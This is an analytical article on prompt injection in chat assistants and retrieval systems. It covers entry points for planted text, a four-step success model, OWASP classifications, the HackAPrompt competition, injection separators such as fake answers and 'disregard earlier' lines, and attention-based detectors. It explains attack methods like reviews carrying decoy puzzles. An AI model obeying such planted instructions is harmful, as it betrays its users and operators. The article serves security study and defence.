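# Where prompt injection enters chat interfaces and retrieval systems

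## How outside text gets into a chat assistant's prompt

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A language model receives a text and continues it. In a prompt injection, someone places words in that text to make the model do something other than the task that the assistant's operator (the company running it) or its user set. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, put prompt injection first for the third year running in its list of risks for language-model applications, published in August 2026. It ranked first despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

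Prompt injection has a top ranking but few incidents, so it is unclear how easy the attack is in practice. That depends largely on how the text reaches the assistant. Someone who wants to mislead an assistant in their own chat can type the text themselves. To reach other people's conversations, they have to leave text somewhere and hope the assistant picks it up.

### How an application assembles a prompt

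The model behind a chat window receives one long text, the prompt, rather than separate messages. The application builds this prompt afresh for every answer. It begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, what tone to take, and what to refuse. The earlier turns of the conversation come next, because the model keeps nothing from one answer to the next and the application has to resend the whole exchange each time. The user's new message follows. If the assistant can search documents or run other programs, the application also adds the passages it found and the results those programs returned, such as a calendar entry or the contents of a web page.

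Software converts all this into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and joins them into a single sequence. It separates the parts with role markers, special tokens that label each part as belonging to the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. A role marker records the channel through which text arrived, but not who wrote it. A user's turn may contain a pasted e-mail from a stranger, and a tool's turn may contain a web page by someone unknown to the operator. Some developers put retrieved passages inside the user's turn, next to the question, while others give them a turn of their own.

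### The retrieval pipeline

When a user asks a question, many assistants fetch passages from a document collection to help them answer. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and the collection is called the corpus. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 papers, traces RAG to a Facebook research team in 2020 and says its purpose is to make answers more accurate and up to date than a model's training data allows.

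Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions. Before any customer writes, the shop's software collects its material: policy pages, product manuals, delivery information and the reviews that customers leave under each product. It extracts the plain text, dropping layout and images, and cuts it into passages. Mu and colleagues describe passage length as a compromise, since long passages blur the central point and short ones break up the meaning. If the software splits a long review into three passages, a sentence that an attacker planted in the review ends up in only one of them. The software selects each passage separately, so the planted sentence reaches the prompt only if that passage is chosen.

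Next, a second model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects have similar lists. When a customer asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question as well, and the retriever, the component that ranks passages, compares the two. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's list, p is the passage's, and the result gets closer to 1 as the directions of the two lists get closer. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The first stands for "headphones" and the second for "returns", and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). The shop's returns policy, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96. A review by a customer who sent her headphones back, at (0.96, 0.28), scores 0.94. The shop's own page on returning washing machines, at (0.28, 0.96),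 scores 0.80, so it ranks below the review. The formula ranks passages by how similar their subject is to the question's, regardless of who wrote them or whether they are true. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that compares the question with the leading candidates more closely, before they pass the top few to the language model.

Suppose the customer asks, "Can I return the wireless headphones I bought if I've opened the box?" The question is about 15 tokens long, and the system prompt is 300. The retriever adds five passages of 300 tokens each, three from the shop's own pages and two from reviews. Ignoring the few role markers, the prompt comes to 300 + 15 + 1,500 = 1,815 tokens. The two reviews account for 600 of them, so strangers wrote 33 percent of the prompt, forty times as much as the customer did. The customer sees none of that text unless the assistant shows its sources.

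### Who can write where

An entry point is any place where someone other than the operator can put text that later reaches the prompt. The shop's assistant has at least two, the message box and the review form. A general-purpose assistant with web access, a mailbox and a memory has many more. The table describes typical designs, but individual products differ.

| Entry point | Who can write there | Does the user see the text? | How long it lasts |
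|---|---|---|---|
| Message box | The user | Yes | The conversation |
| Pasted text | The author of whatever the user copied | Yes, though few people reread a long paste | The conversation |
| Prefilled link (a web address that opens the assistant with a message already in the box) | Whoever made the link | Only if the user reads the box before the message goes off | One conversation for each person who follows the link |
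| Uploaded file | The file's author and later editors | Only what the file displays | The conversation, or as long as the user keeps the file in the assistant |
| Conversation history | The user, the assistant and the authors of anything fetched earlier | The messages, yes; fetched material, often not | Until the conversation ends or the application trims it |
| Saved memory (notes the assistant keeps between conversations) | The assistant, drawing on whatever stood in the prompt | Only on opening the list of memories | Until someone deletes the note |
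| Web page | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Rarely, since the assistant reads the page for the user | As long as the page stays up |
| E-mail | Anyone who has the address | If the user opens the message | As long as the mailbox keeps it |
| Shared document | Anyone with editing rights | If the user opens it and reads that far | Until an editor removes it |
| Review or support ticket | Any customer, sometimes anyone at all | Seldom | Until the operator deletes it and updates the index |

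Security companies list much the same carriers; CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, for instance, names documents and e-mails. The last two columns matter as much as the list itself. A review may stay in the corpus for years and turn up in the prompts of unrelated customers, whereas a message typed into the box disappears with the conversation. Visibility offers less protection than it seems to, because software can extract text that readers can't see, such as white letters on a white page. According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, injected text need not be readable by people, so long as the model parses it.

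In direct injection, the person using the assistant sends the injected text through the chat interface. In indirect injection, an attacker plants the text in outside material that the system later reads on someone else's behalf. Prefilled links and pasted e-mails fit neither definition cleanly, because the user sends the message but a stranger wrote the injected text. In both cases the user is the victim and unknowingly delivers the attack.

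Planted text need not contain a hostile command. A distractor is text irrelevant to the task that can lower the quality of the answer, whether or not anyone meant it to. If one of the two headphone reviews devotes its 300 tokens to a faulty battery and a rude courier, it is a distractor, even though an ordinary annoyed customer wrote it. A distraction attack deliberately uses such material to draw a model away from its task. It may use a decoy task, which is an unrelated problem planted in the prompt with a request to solve it, such as an arithmetic puzzle in the middle of a review. The author's intention makes no difference to the customer asking about her headphones, but it matters to anyone counting attacks, who should not include reviews that merely ramble.

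### Four steps between planting and effect

For planted text to do its work, four things have to happen. The site, mailbox or review form must accept the text. The text must survive extraction, so that it is still there after the software has stripped and cut the page. The retriever, or whatever else decides what goes into the prompt, must select it. And once in the prompt, it must change the answer in the way the attacker wanted. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the steps before it:

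P(success) = P(accepted) × P(extracted | accepted) × P(selected | accepted, extracted) × P(answer changed | accepted, extracted, selected)

Some invented figures for the shop illustrate the scale. The moderators let 90 percent of such reviews through, and 90 percent of those come out of extraction intact. The retriever places the relevant passage in the top five for one headphone question in ten, and the model's answer then changes half the time. Such a review therefore has about a 4 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5) of changing the answer to a given headphone question.

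An experimenter who puts the planted text directly into the prompt measures only the last factor and reports an attack success rate (the share of trials in which the planted text achieved its stated aim) of 50 percent. One who submits reviews to the shop and asks one question about each would report 4 percent. Both figures are correct, but the studies will seem to disagree to anyone who doesn't check where each trial began.

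The review becomes more likely to mislead someone as more customers ask questions. Acceptance and extraction happen only once, when the review enters the corpus, but selection and effect get a new chance with every customer. If 100 customers ask differently worded questions, and if their chances are independent, the probability that the review misleads at least one of them is 0.81 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 81 percent. So an attack that fails with 96 customers in 100 may still suit an attacker who does not care which customer it reaches, though it is a poor way to target a particular person.

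Some entry points skip the selection step. Text in the message box goes in without being selected, and a user who asks for a summary of a certain web page has already selected it. When an attacker poisons the corpus, Mu and colleagues say the planted text must resemble the target question closely enough for the retriever to rank it near the top, and must then be misleading enough to override the answer the model would otherwise have given. These requirements can conflict. A request to solve a puzzle has little to do with headphones, so including it in a passage may lower the passage's rank for a question about headphones. Experiments on retrieval have found that planted text rarely gets selected unaided.

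### How the standard classifications divide the entry points

OWASP classifies prompt injection by route. In its 2025 text, direct injection covers any user input that alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways, whether or not the user meant it to, and indirect injection covers input from outside sources such as websites and files. The earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01* treated direct injection as another name for jailbreaking, in which a malicious user overwrote or exposed the system prompt. Unlike that version, the 2025 text also covers a user who unknowingly pastes in a paragraph containing an injection.

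The newest edition of OWASP's top 10 (2026) keeps prompt injection as a single category. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists two neighbouring categories separately, data and model poisoning and vector and embedding weaknesses. The planted review could plausibly fall under all three. Invicti (2026), a security vendor, reports that OWASP has widened the injection entry to include planted text that persists in an assistant's memory. It also reports that OWASP examined a body of real incidents for the first time, and that these did not always support the community vote on which the ranking mainly rests. Prompt injection's first place therefore mainly reflects what practitioners worry about.

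The RAG surveys classify attacks by system component instead. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows a document through six stages, from the outside source to the delivered answer, and identifies four surfaces where an attacker can act: poisoning the corpus before retrieval, manipulating the retrieval itself, exploiting the retrieved text once it is in the prompt, and extracting private material. The survey leaves out attacks confined to the user's own message, because these need no outside documents. It therefore covers the message box, the most familiar entry point, only when someone uses it to steer retrieval or to extract what the corpus holds. It also covers saved memory, and treats notes planted there as a form of poisoning because they can persist from one session to the next.

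Mu and colleagues use three modules: the building of the database, the retriever and the generator, which is the language model that writes the answer. The two surveys differ in how they classify the case that matters most here, an outside document that carries an instruction. Mu and colleagues place it under the building of the database, where the document comes in. Xu and colleagues have a surface for instructions that act from within retrieved text, but they assign each paper to the earliest point at which the attacker intervenes. They therefore count 42 of their 64 attack papers as poisoning, although several of the 42 describe planted documents that carry commands. They count only one as exploitation of retrieved text, the 2023 paper in which Greshake and colleagues gave the first account of indirect injection. That low count results largely from the classification rule, so it is not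 good evidence that few researchers study instructions in retrieved text.

### A claim about ease, and the source behind it

None of these schemes gives a figure for how often or how easily the attacks succeed, though one taxonomy makes claims about frequency and ease. In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) describe fifty attacks on language models and assess the danger of each for schools and universities. One is the "decoy and distraction" attack, in which off-topic or confusing material shifts the model away from the main question. They write that such attacks are frequently seen in chat interfaces and information retrieval systems, where off-topic details "can be embedded easily". They cite a single paper for both claims.

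*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports on HackAPrompt, a public competition held in 2023. The competition used ten prompt templates, each of which gave a model an ordinary job such as translating a sentence. Contestants typed text into a gap in the template and tried to make the model output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models: GPT-3, the ChatGPT of the time and Google's Flan-T5-XXL.

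Contestants solved nine of the ten templates within the first few days, but nobody ever solved the last, which allowed only emojis. Of the 560,161 prompts tried in the practice area, 7.7 percent succeeded, compared with 83.2 percent of the 41,596 formally submitted for a score. This gap would be expected if contestants experimented in practice and submitted what had already worked. A single attempt usually failed, but a persistent group competing for prize money nearly always found a prompt that worked.

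The competition therefore supports only a limited claim about ease. It showed that people who typed directly into the prompt could override the instructions of these three models, which newer ones have since replaced. It measured only the last of the four steps. Each contestant's text went into a gap in the template, so it did not have to be selected or extracted, although a few templates filtered or altered it. Schulhoff and colleagues state that every prompt in the competition was a direct injection. They modelled some of their templates on retrieval-augmented applications, but no contestant planted a document and waited for a retriever to find it, so the competition has no data on how easily anyone can embed text in a retrieval system.

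Schulhoff and colleagues also write little about distraction. In an appendix, they describe "distractor instructions", a technique taken from an earlier paper by Wei and colleagues, in which the attacker gives the model several unrelated tasks and then tells it to carry out only one of them. The attacker uses the unrelated tasks to obtain the set phrase, whereas in the attack that Zahid and colleagues describe, the attacker wants the off-topic answer itself. In "context overflow", another trick from the competition, contestants padded their input with thousands of tokens of irrelevant text so that the model had room for only a few words of output and could not continue after the phrase. This trick exploits a length limit and does not depend on distracting the model from its task.

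Schulhoff and colleagues had GPT-4 sort 1,000 of the competition's prompts by technique, and its labels agreed with their own about 75 percent of the time. Setting aside the simple and compound instructions found in almost every prompt, they name one technique as the most common in their text and another in their chart's caption, and neither is distraction. Even a consistent count would have described the habits of contestants, who lost points for long prompts and earned double points for beating ChatGPT. It would not have measured how often people attack working products.

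A literature survey can show that researchers have described an attack, what they call it and where they think it enters. Zahid and colleagues searched three databases, narrowed 1,542 records to 60 studies and added ten from a manual search. Xu and colleagues began with 17,256 records, used a language model for much of the screening and ended with 135. Surveys are good for finding gaps, but each claim in a survey is only as well supported as the study it cites. Counts of papers measure researchers' interests, so the 42 papers on poisoning do not mean that two-thirds of real attacks on RAG systems are poisonings.

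Zahid and colleagues also give each attack a danger score, the average of five ratings from 0 to 10. They rate distraction 5 for damage, 7.5 for reproducibility, 10 for exploitability, 5 for the number of people affected and 7.5 for discoverability, for an average of 7, or "high". They say the ratings are their team's subjective judgement and that other experts would probably rate the attacks differently. The 10 for exploitability is hard to reconcile with their taxonomy. On their scale, a 10 means that an attack needs no particular skill, or only tools and information available to anyone, but in their taxonomy they rate distraction as moderately complex because the attacker has to understand how a model weighs the parts of its prompt. They ran no experiment that could decide between the two ratings, and they list simulated attacks on educational tools, such as the learning platform Moodle,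 as future work.

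## Why a model does not keep instructions and data apart

Planted text that reaches the prompt must still change the model's answer for the attack to succeed. The theoretical explanation of why it can starts with the fact that nothing in the prompt forces the model to treat one part as instructions and another as data.

### The formal definition

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, divide every task into an instruction and the data it applies to. An application joins its target instruction sᵗ to its target data xᵗ and sends both to a model f, so the user gets back f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where ⊕ means putting one text after another. The attacker can't alter the instruction but can modify the data. It is a prompt injection if the application then carries out a task of the attacker's choosing, the injected task, instead of the target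 task. The injected task has an instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ of its own, and in the simplest attack the attacker just appends them:

x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ

Here x̃ is the compromised data. Other attacks put a separator before the injected instruction, such as a line break, a sentence telling the model to disregard what came earlier, or a fake answer suggesting that the original task is finished. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) restates the definition so that the attacker inserts a separator and then an injected instruction into the data. This is narrower than the original definition and leaves out the simple attack, which the paper's own experiments include. In Liu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, the simple attack scored 0.62 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding a fake answer raised that only to 0.70.

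In the shop example, the target instruction is the system prompt together with the customer's question about her opened headphones, and the target data is the five retrieved passages. Suppose an attacker opens a review with a few sentences about returning headphones, which help it rank highly. The attacker then adds a line implying that the customer already has her answer (the separator), a request to solve an arithmetic puzzle (the injected instruction), and the puzzle's numbers (the injected data). The attack has worked if the assistant replies with the solution.

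The definition leaves out some texts that would serve the customer just as badly. The review about the battery and the rude courier contains no instruction, so it is only a distractor. A review falsely claiming that the shop refuses opened boxes isn't an injection either, because Liu and colleagues exclude bare data. If the assistant answers the question and then solves the puzzle, it has not done the injected task *instead of* the target task, so anyone measuring attacks has to decide how to count that reply.

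Liu and colleagues tested ten models on seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, using each task both as the target and as the injected one. Their strongest attack, which combined several separators, averaged 0.62 over the ten models. This score measures how well the model did the injected task rather than how often the attack succeeded, so a model that obeyed the attacker but summarized badly would lower it. When they compared each reply with the one the model gave to the injected task alone, the average match was 0.78. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and score. All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers are of historical interest, but later researchers still use the definition.

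### The comparison with SQL injection

Database programmers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases, and largely solved it. Suppose the shop's website has a box for looking up an order by surname. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into the text of its query, so a visitor who types database commands can get the database to run them. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database determines what the query does before it handles the surname, so it only compares what the visitor typed with the surnames on file, even if the visitor typed a command.

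David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. On this view, designers should limit what the model can do, since they can't rely on it to ignore injected instructions.

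Role markers don't supply the missing separation, because they too are only tokens. In training, a model learns that text after a system marker usually sets the rules and text after a tool marker usually doesn't, but other cues can outweigh this association. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tests this with probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it has assigned to a piece of text. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary web text placed inside different role tags, so that the probes would learn the tags and not the style of writing that normally goes with them. When a text's style conflicted with its tag, the probes indicated that the model assigned the role mainly by style.

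Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, summarize a result from the same line of work. Over 1,000 sampled trials, planted text succeeded 2 percent of the time when its internal representation in the model was least like that of a user's words, and 70 percent when it was most like it. A model could therefore give a review written like a customer's question the authority of the customer's turn, even though the review arrived in a tool's turn.

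The usual reply to David C is that better training can strengthen the cues. He accepts that training models to rank instructions by source, which developers already do, and marking data more clearly can lower the risk. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's architecture to separate instructions from data. The altered models scored significantly higher than ordinary ones on a test of separation and were similarly useful. The researchers credit the architecture because the fine-tuning included no special safety measures. This suggests that language models need not handle instructions and data identically, but a higher separation score does not guarantee separation as a parameterised query does.

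In the shop example, suppose training cuts the chance that a selected review changes the answer from 50 percent to 1 percent. If the other invented figures stay the same, the chance that the review misleads at least one of 100 customers falls from 81 percent to about 8 percent, but with 1,000 customers it is about 51 percent. David C argues convincingly against promising complete protection, but the argument is little help in judging how easy the attack is, because it sets no lower limit on the chance that a selected review changes the answer.

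### What attention measurements found

Some researchers have studied what happens inside models when an injection works. The models are transformers, networks that process a prompt in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. For any token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines information from them in proportion. The last token of the prompt matters most here because the model predicts the first token of its answer from that position. If a head there puts a total weight of 0.6 on the shop's instruction and 0.4 on the passages, it draws mostly on the instruction.

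Hung and colleagues summed the attention weight each head put on the original instruction from this last position. Certain heads put a lot of weight there when the data was clean, but much of it moved to the injected instruction when the data contained one. They call this shift the distraction effect. Attacks that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction, but this correlation doesn't show whether the shift causes the model to obey the injected instruction.

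They turned the effect into a detector, Attention Tracker. To find the useful heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second set by appending a simple injection to each. They kept a head only if

μ(clean) − kσ(clean) > μ(attack) + kσ(attack)

where μ is the head's average attention to the instruction, σ is the standard deviation, and k is 4. The two sets of readings therefore had to lie far apart. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 0.3 percent of the heads passed, or roughly three out of 1,024. The detector averages the attention these heads pay to the instruction, which gives a "focus score", and flags any input whose score falls below a threshold.

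Hung and colleagues tested this on five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2, Phi-3, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Attention Tracker scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a benchmark derived from Liu and colleagues' work and 0.97 to 0.99 on a second collection of injections. The score depended heavily on the choice of heads. For Llama 3 on the second collection, using every head gave 0.82, and raising k from 4 to 5 lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.87.

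The detector did worse on longer material. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, ran it on the same five models with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools and meets planted instructions in the results. For most of the model families, detection was close to chance. They blame the long, structured tool results, which broke the method's assumptions about where attention normally goes. They tested only 51 AgentDojo cases, but *AttnTrace* (2025) also notes that the detector's best threshold changes with context length. Hung and colleagues, however, had found that length made little difference. The shop's prompt has 1,500 tokens of passages and a 15-token question, so it looks more like the long material on which the detector did poorly.

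Gupta and Tembey, who work at a security vendor, tested Attention Tracker on two newer models, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. They split 2,000 attacks on each model by whether the model obeyed, then compared each group with 1,000 harmless prompts. Attention Tracker scored 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma for successful attacks, but 0.69 and 0.64 for failed ones. PIShield, a detector trained to recognize that an injection is present, did better on the failed attacks with both models. The attention shift therefore seems to reflect whether planted text has taken control of the answer, which gives some support to Hung and colleagues' account of the mechanism. An operator using Attention Tracker would also miss many failed attempts and lose the warning they provide.

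### How irrelevant text weakens an answer

Text that contains no instructions can still lower a model's accuracy, and Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *The Intrusion Pathway*. In their running example, a model has to complete a sentence about the capital of Germany. They measured the logit of "Berlin", the raw score the model gives the word before converting all the scores into probabilities. A short remark that computers are useful, placed before the sentence, lowered the logit by 1.1, and a longer remark about computers lowered it by 2.3. A drop of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" about tenfold against any word whose score hasn't changed. A false statement that the capital was Munich lowered the logit only slightly more, by 2.6.

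The effect was smaller when averaged over many facts. A short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five open models tested and raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. A paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it by 0.5 to 1.9 in all five.

Kukreja and colleagues then traced the irrelevant words through the network. The layers that add associated facts to a word still did so for "Germany", so the model still had the information it needed, but they also did so for "computers". "Parroting heads" copied words from the irrelevant text to the last position. Another group of heads, which attend to the kind of answer a question calls for, gave the irrelevant text about 1 percent of their attention.

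Kukreja and colleagues use the term "intrusion heads" for a small set of heads that attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer. To see why, they split each head's output into the part from the irrelevant text and the part from everything else. The irrelevant part promoted computer-related words but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin", the right answer. Support for "Berlin" fell mainly because the same heads now contributed less from the question itself.

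They tested this account by intervening in the models. In one late layer, they replaced the entire internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the irrelevant text. This recovered an average of 97.6 percent of the lost accuracy across four benchmarks of arithmetic, general and biomedical questions. The result shows that nearly all the damage can be reversed at that one position, but the method can't serve as a defence because it requires a clean copy of the prompt. They also blocked about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1 percent of its heads, from attending to the context at the last position. This recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy without a clean copy.

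Results varied widely around that average. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two supporting paragraphs, eight extra paragraphs cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68 to 18 percent, and blocking the heads raised it to 47 percent. With four extra paragraphs, blocking the heads made no difference. For the biomedical questions, the main text gives a recovery of 63 percent, but a summary in the appendix gives 45 percent, and using that figure would lower the overall average to about 52 percent. The mask also cannot distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and a retrieval system's prompt often contains both. When Kukreja and colleagues put useful and irrelevant text in the same prompt and blocked the heads' access to both, the right answer became less likely in three of the five models.

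This is probably a different mechanism from the one Hung and colleagues describe. In both, a few heads shift some of their attention to outside text. But an injected instruction gives the model another task, whereas the remark about computers only makes the answer worse by reducing the weight on the question. Hung and colleagues also found their heads mostly in the first few or middle layers, while in four of the five models, most of the intrusion heads were in the last third of the layers. This difference in location is suggestive at best, because the two groups used different models and selection rules, and Kukreja and colleagues did not test adversarial text. The puzzle in the shop's review might well trigger both mechanisms, because it is an instruction and is also unrelated to headphones.

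### What this implies for closed commercial models

All these internal measurements come from models whose weights anyone can download. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that normally only the developer of a closed model can see its attention scores, so outsiders can't run an attention tracker on Gemini or ChatGPT. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google ran one on the same model it had used to generate its attacks.

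Similar shifts plausibly occur in closed models, given the results from open ones, but the details may differ. Researchers have to select the heads separately for each model, and Kukreja and colleagues mainly studied base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B with its chat-trained version, the intrusion heads ranked similarly in both. But when they blocked ten heads in tests with a long irrelevant paragraph, the base model did slightly better and the chat version slightly worse.

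Even a complete map of a model's attention would not give an attack success rate, because a shift in attention doesn't always change the answer. Liu and colleagues got their GPT-4 figures without access to its internals, by sending it prompts and scoring the replies. They put the instruction in the system turn and the compromised data in the user's turn, and the attacks often worked despite the role markers. This was a weak test of the markers, though, because chat models learn to follow instructions in the user's turn. Planted text in a retrieved passage may instead arrive under a tool's marker, and outsiders can only find out how a closed model treats it there by running attacks and counting how many succeed.

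## Experiments with distracting text already in the prompt

The simplest way to test the effect of distracting text is to write it directly into the prompt and count the answers that change. These experiments cover only the last of the four steps.

Extra text can do harm in several ways. It can lower accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. It can also flip individual answers, and accuracy may hardly move if some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Finally, it can raise the cost of an answer by making the model write more before it replies, even if the reply is still correct. The effect depends partly on the kind of text, such as a review that rambles about a courier, a review that misstates the returns policy, or a puzzle with a request to solve it. Most researchers have tested only one or two of these kinds.

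### Irrelevant text

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy problems from a collection of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The added sentence gives the number of kilometres her neighbour rides to the bus station every day, which doesn't change the answer that she needs 8 more tickets. The researchers produced 58,052 altered problems by varying the sentence's topic, the people in it and the size of its number.

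The experiments tested Codex and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models that newer ones have long since replaced. Of the problems the models could solve in their original form, there were at most 18 percent for which they also solved every altered version. A single wrong answer to any version made the whole problem count as a failure, so this result doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 82 percent. For example, if each problem had 40 versions and a model had an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right, it would pass only about 13 percent of the problems.

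The models could still do the sums. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each altered problem, at least one was correct in up to 99.7 percent of cases. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information also helped. Accuracy depended on how many words the added sentence shared with the problem, but little on the size of the number in it. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later built a benchmark with tighter control over the distractors and found that irrelevant text affected both the reasoning steps that models chose and the arithmetic within those steps.

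Newer models look much more robust when judged only by average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models, including several from 2026, on four benchmarks of general knowledge, science and short factual questions. Before each question they inserted a separate user message containing about 10,000 tokens of made-up words formed from random letters. They collected 20 answers to each question without this text and 20 with it. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points for gpt-5.5 and 2.1 points for gpt-5.4.

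Accuracy on individual questions changed more than these averages show. Suppose the shop tests its assistant on ten questions and asks each one many times. Without any added text, the assistant answers nine of them correctly 90 percent of the time and the tenth, about gift cards, 30 percent of the time, for an average of 84 percent. With a long irrelevant review in the prompt, accuracy drops from 90 to 30 percent on the headphone question and rises from 30 to 90 percent on the gift card question. The average is still 84 percent, but customers who ask about headphones now usually get a wrong answer.

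Zhang, Koyejo and Yang use two measures to detect this. The first, instability, is the average size of the change, regardless of its direction:

I = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

N is the number of questions, and Δᵢ is the change in the chance of a correct answer to question i. In the shop's test, two questions each changed by 0.6, so instability is 1.2/10, or 12 percent. The second measure is the average drop among the tenth of questions with the largest drops. In the shop's test, that is the headphone question alone, which dropped 60 points. Repeated sampling produces some variation even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers estimated this noise and subtracted it from both measures. The table gives some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

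| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (%) | Drop in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect, as did randomly chosen web pages. But random text would make a poor attack because its effects are hard to predict. The changes on individual questions were uncorrelated between models, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. The added text was somewhat more likely to change an answer if the model was already unsure of it, but this didn't predict whether the change would be for better or worse. Someone who filled a review with gibberish would therefore not know whether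 it would spoil or improve the assistant's answer about headphones, so for the shop this is more a problem of reliability than of security.

The figures probably also overstate the effect on assistants that reason before they answer, because Zhang, Koyejo and Yang turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it as low as possible. Raising gpt-5.4 from no reasoning to a low setting sharply reduced both measures. Going from medium to high did not further reduce the drop in the worst tenth, so some questions remained vulnerable.

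*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses from text chosen at random. It took eleven existing datasets and added either a random document or a random conversation to the prompt for each problem. Both studies include the model gpt-oss-120b and the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, so they can be roughly compared. Made-up words lowered the model's accuracy by 2.1 points, a random document by 2.9, and a random conversation by 12.3, from 78.2 to 65.9 percent. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang likewise found that gpt-5.4 was least stable when the added text was a series of unrelated questions and answers. Text that resembles a conversation may disturb a chat model more than a document does, which would matter in long chats.

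### Misleading text close to the subject

A review about returning a different pair of headphones is harder to ignore than a string of random letters. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a score for how strongly a passage misleads a model. They gave the model a question and a passage that did not contain the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't help. The score is the probability that the model answers anyway:

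DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where q is the question and p is the passage. A passage that scores 0.9 would draw an answer nine times in ten, although the model should have declined. The score itself doesn't show that the passage would do harm when the right information is also in the prompt, so they tested this separately. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a question and the passage that answered it, and then added a second passage.

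A passage that scored below 0.2 lowered the models' accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while one that scored above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the smallest drop in the second case, from 81.1 to 75.2 percent. In one example, the question was which film featured the song "On the Road Again". The first passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the second mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular but mistaken answer. Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

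Better search made the problem worse. Among passages that did not contain the answer, those that the retriever ranked higher were more distracting on average, and adding a reranker increased the effect among the top few. The shop's software would likewise choose the review about headphones over the page on washing machines, and the review is more likely to mislead. Amiraz and colleagues also found that the same passages tended to distract different models, and concluded that the effect depends mainly on the passage. An attacker could therefore find distracting passages using an open model and then plant them for another model. There are exceptions, such as the passage about the misconception, which scored 1.00 with Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 with Llama-3.3-70B.

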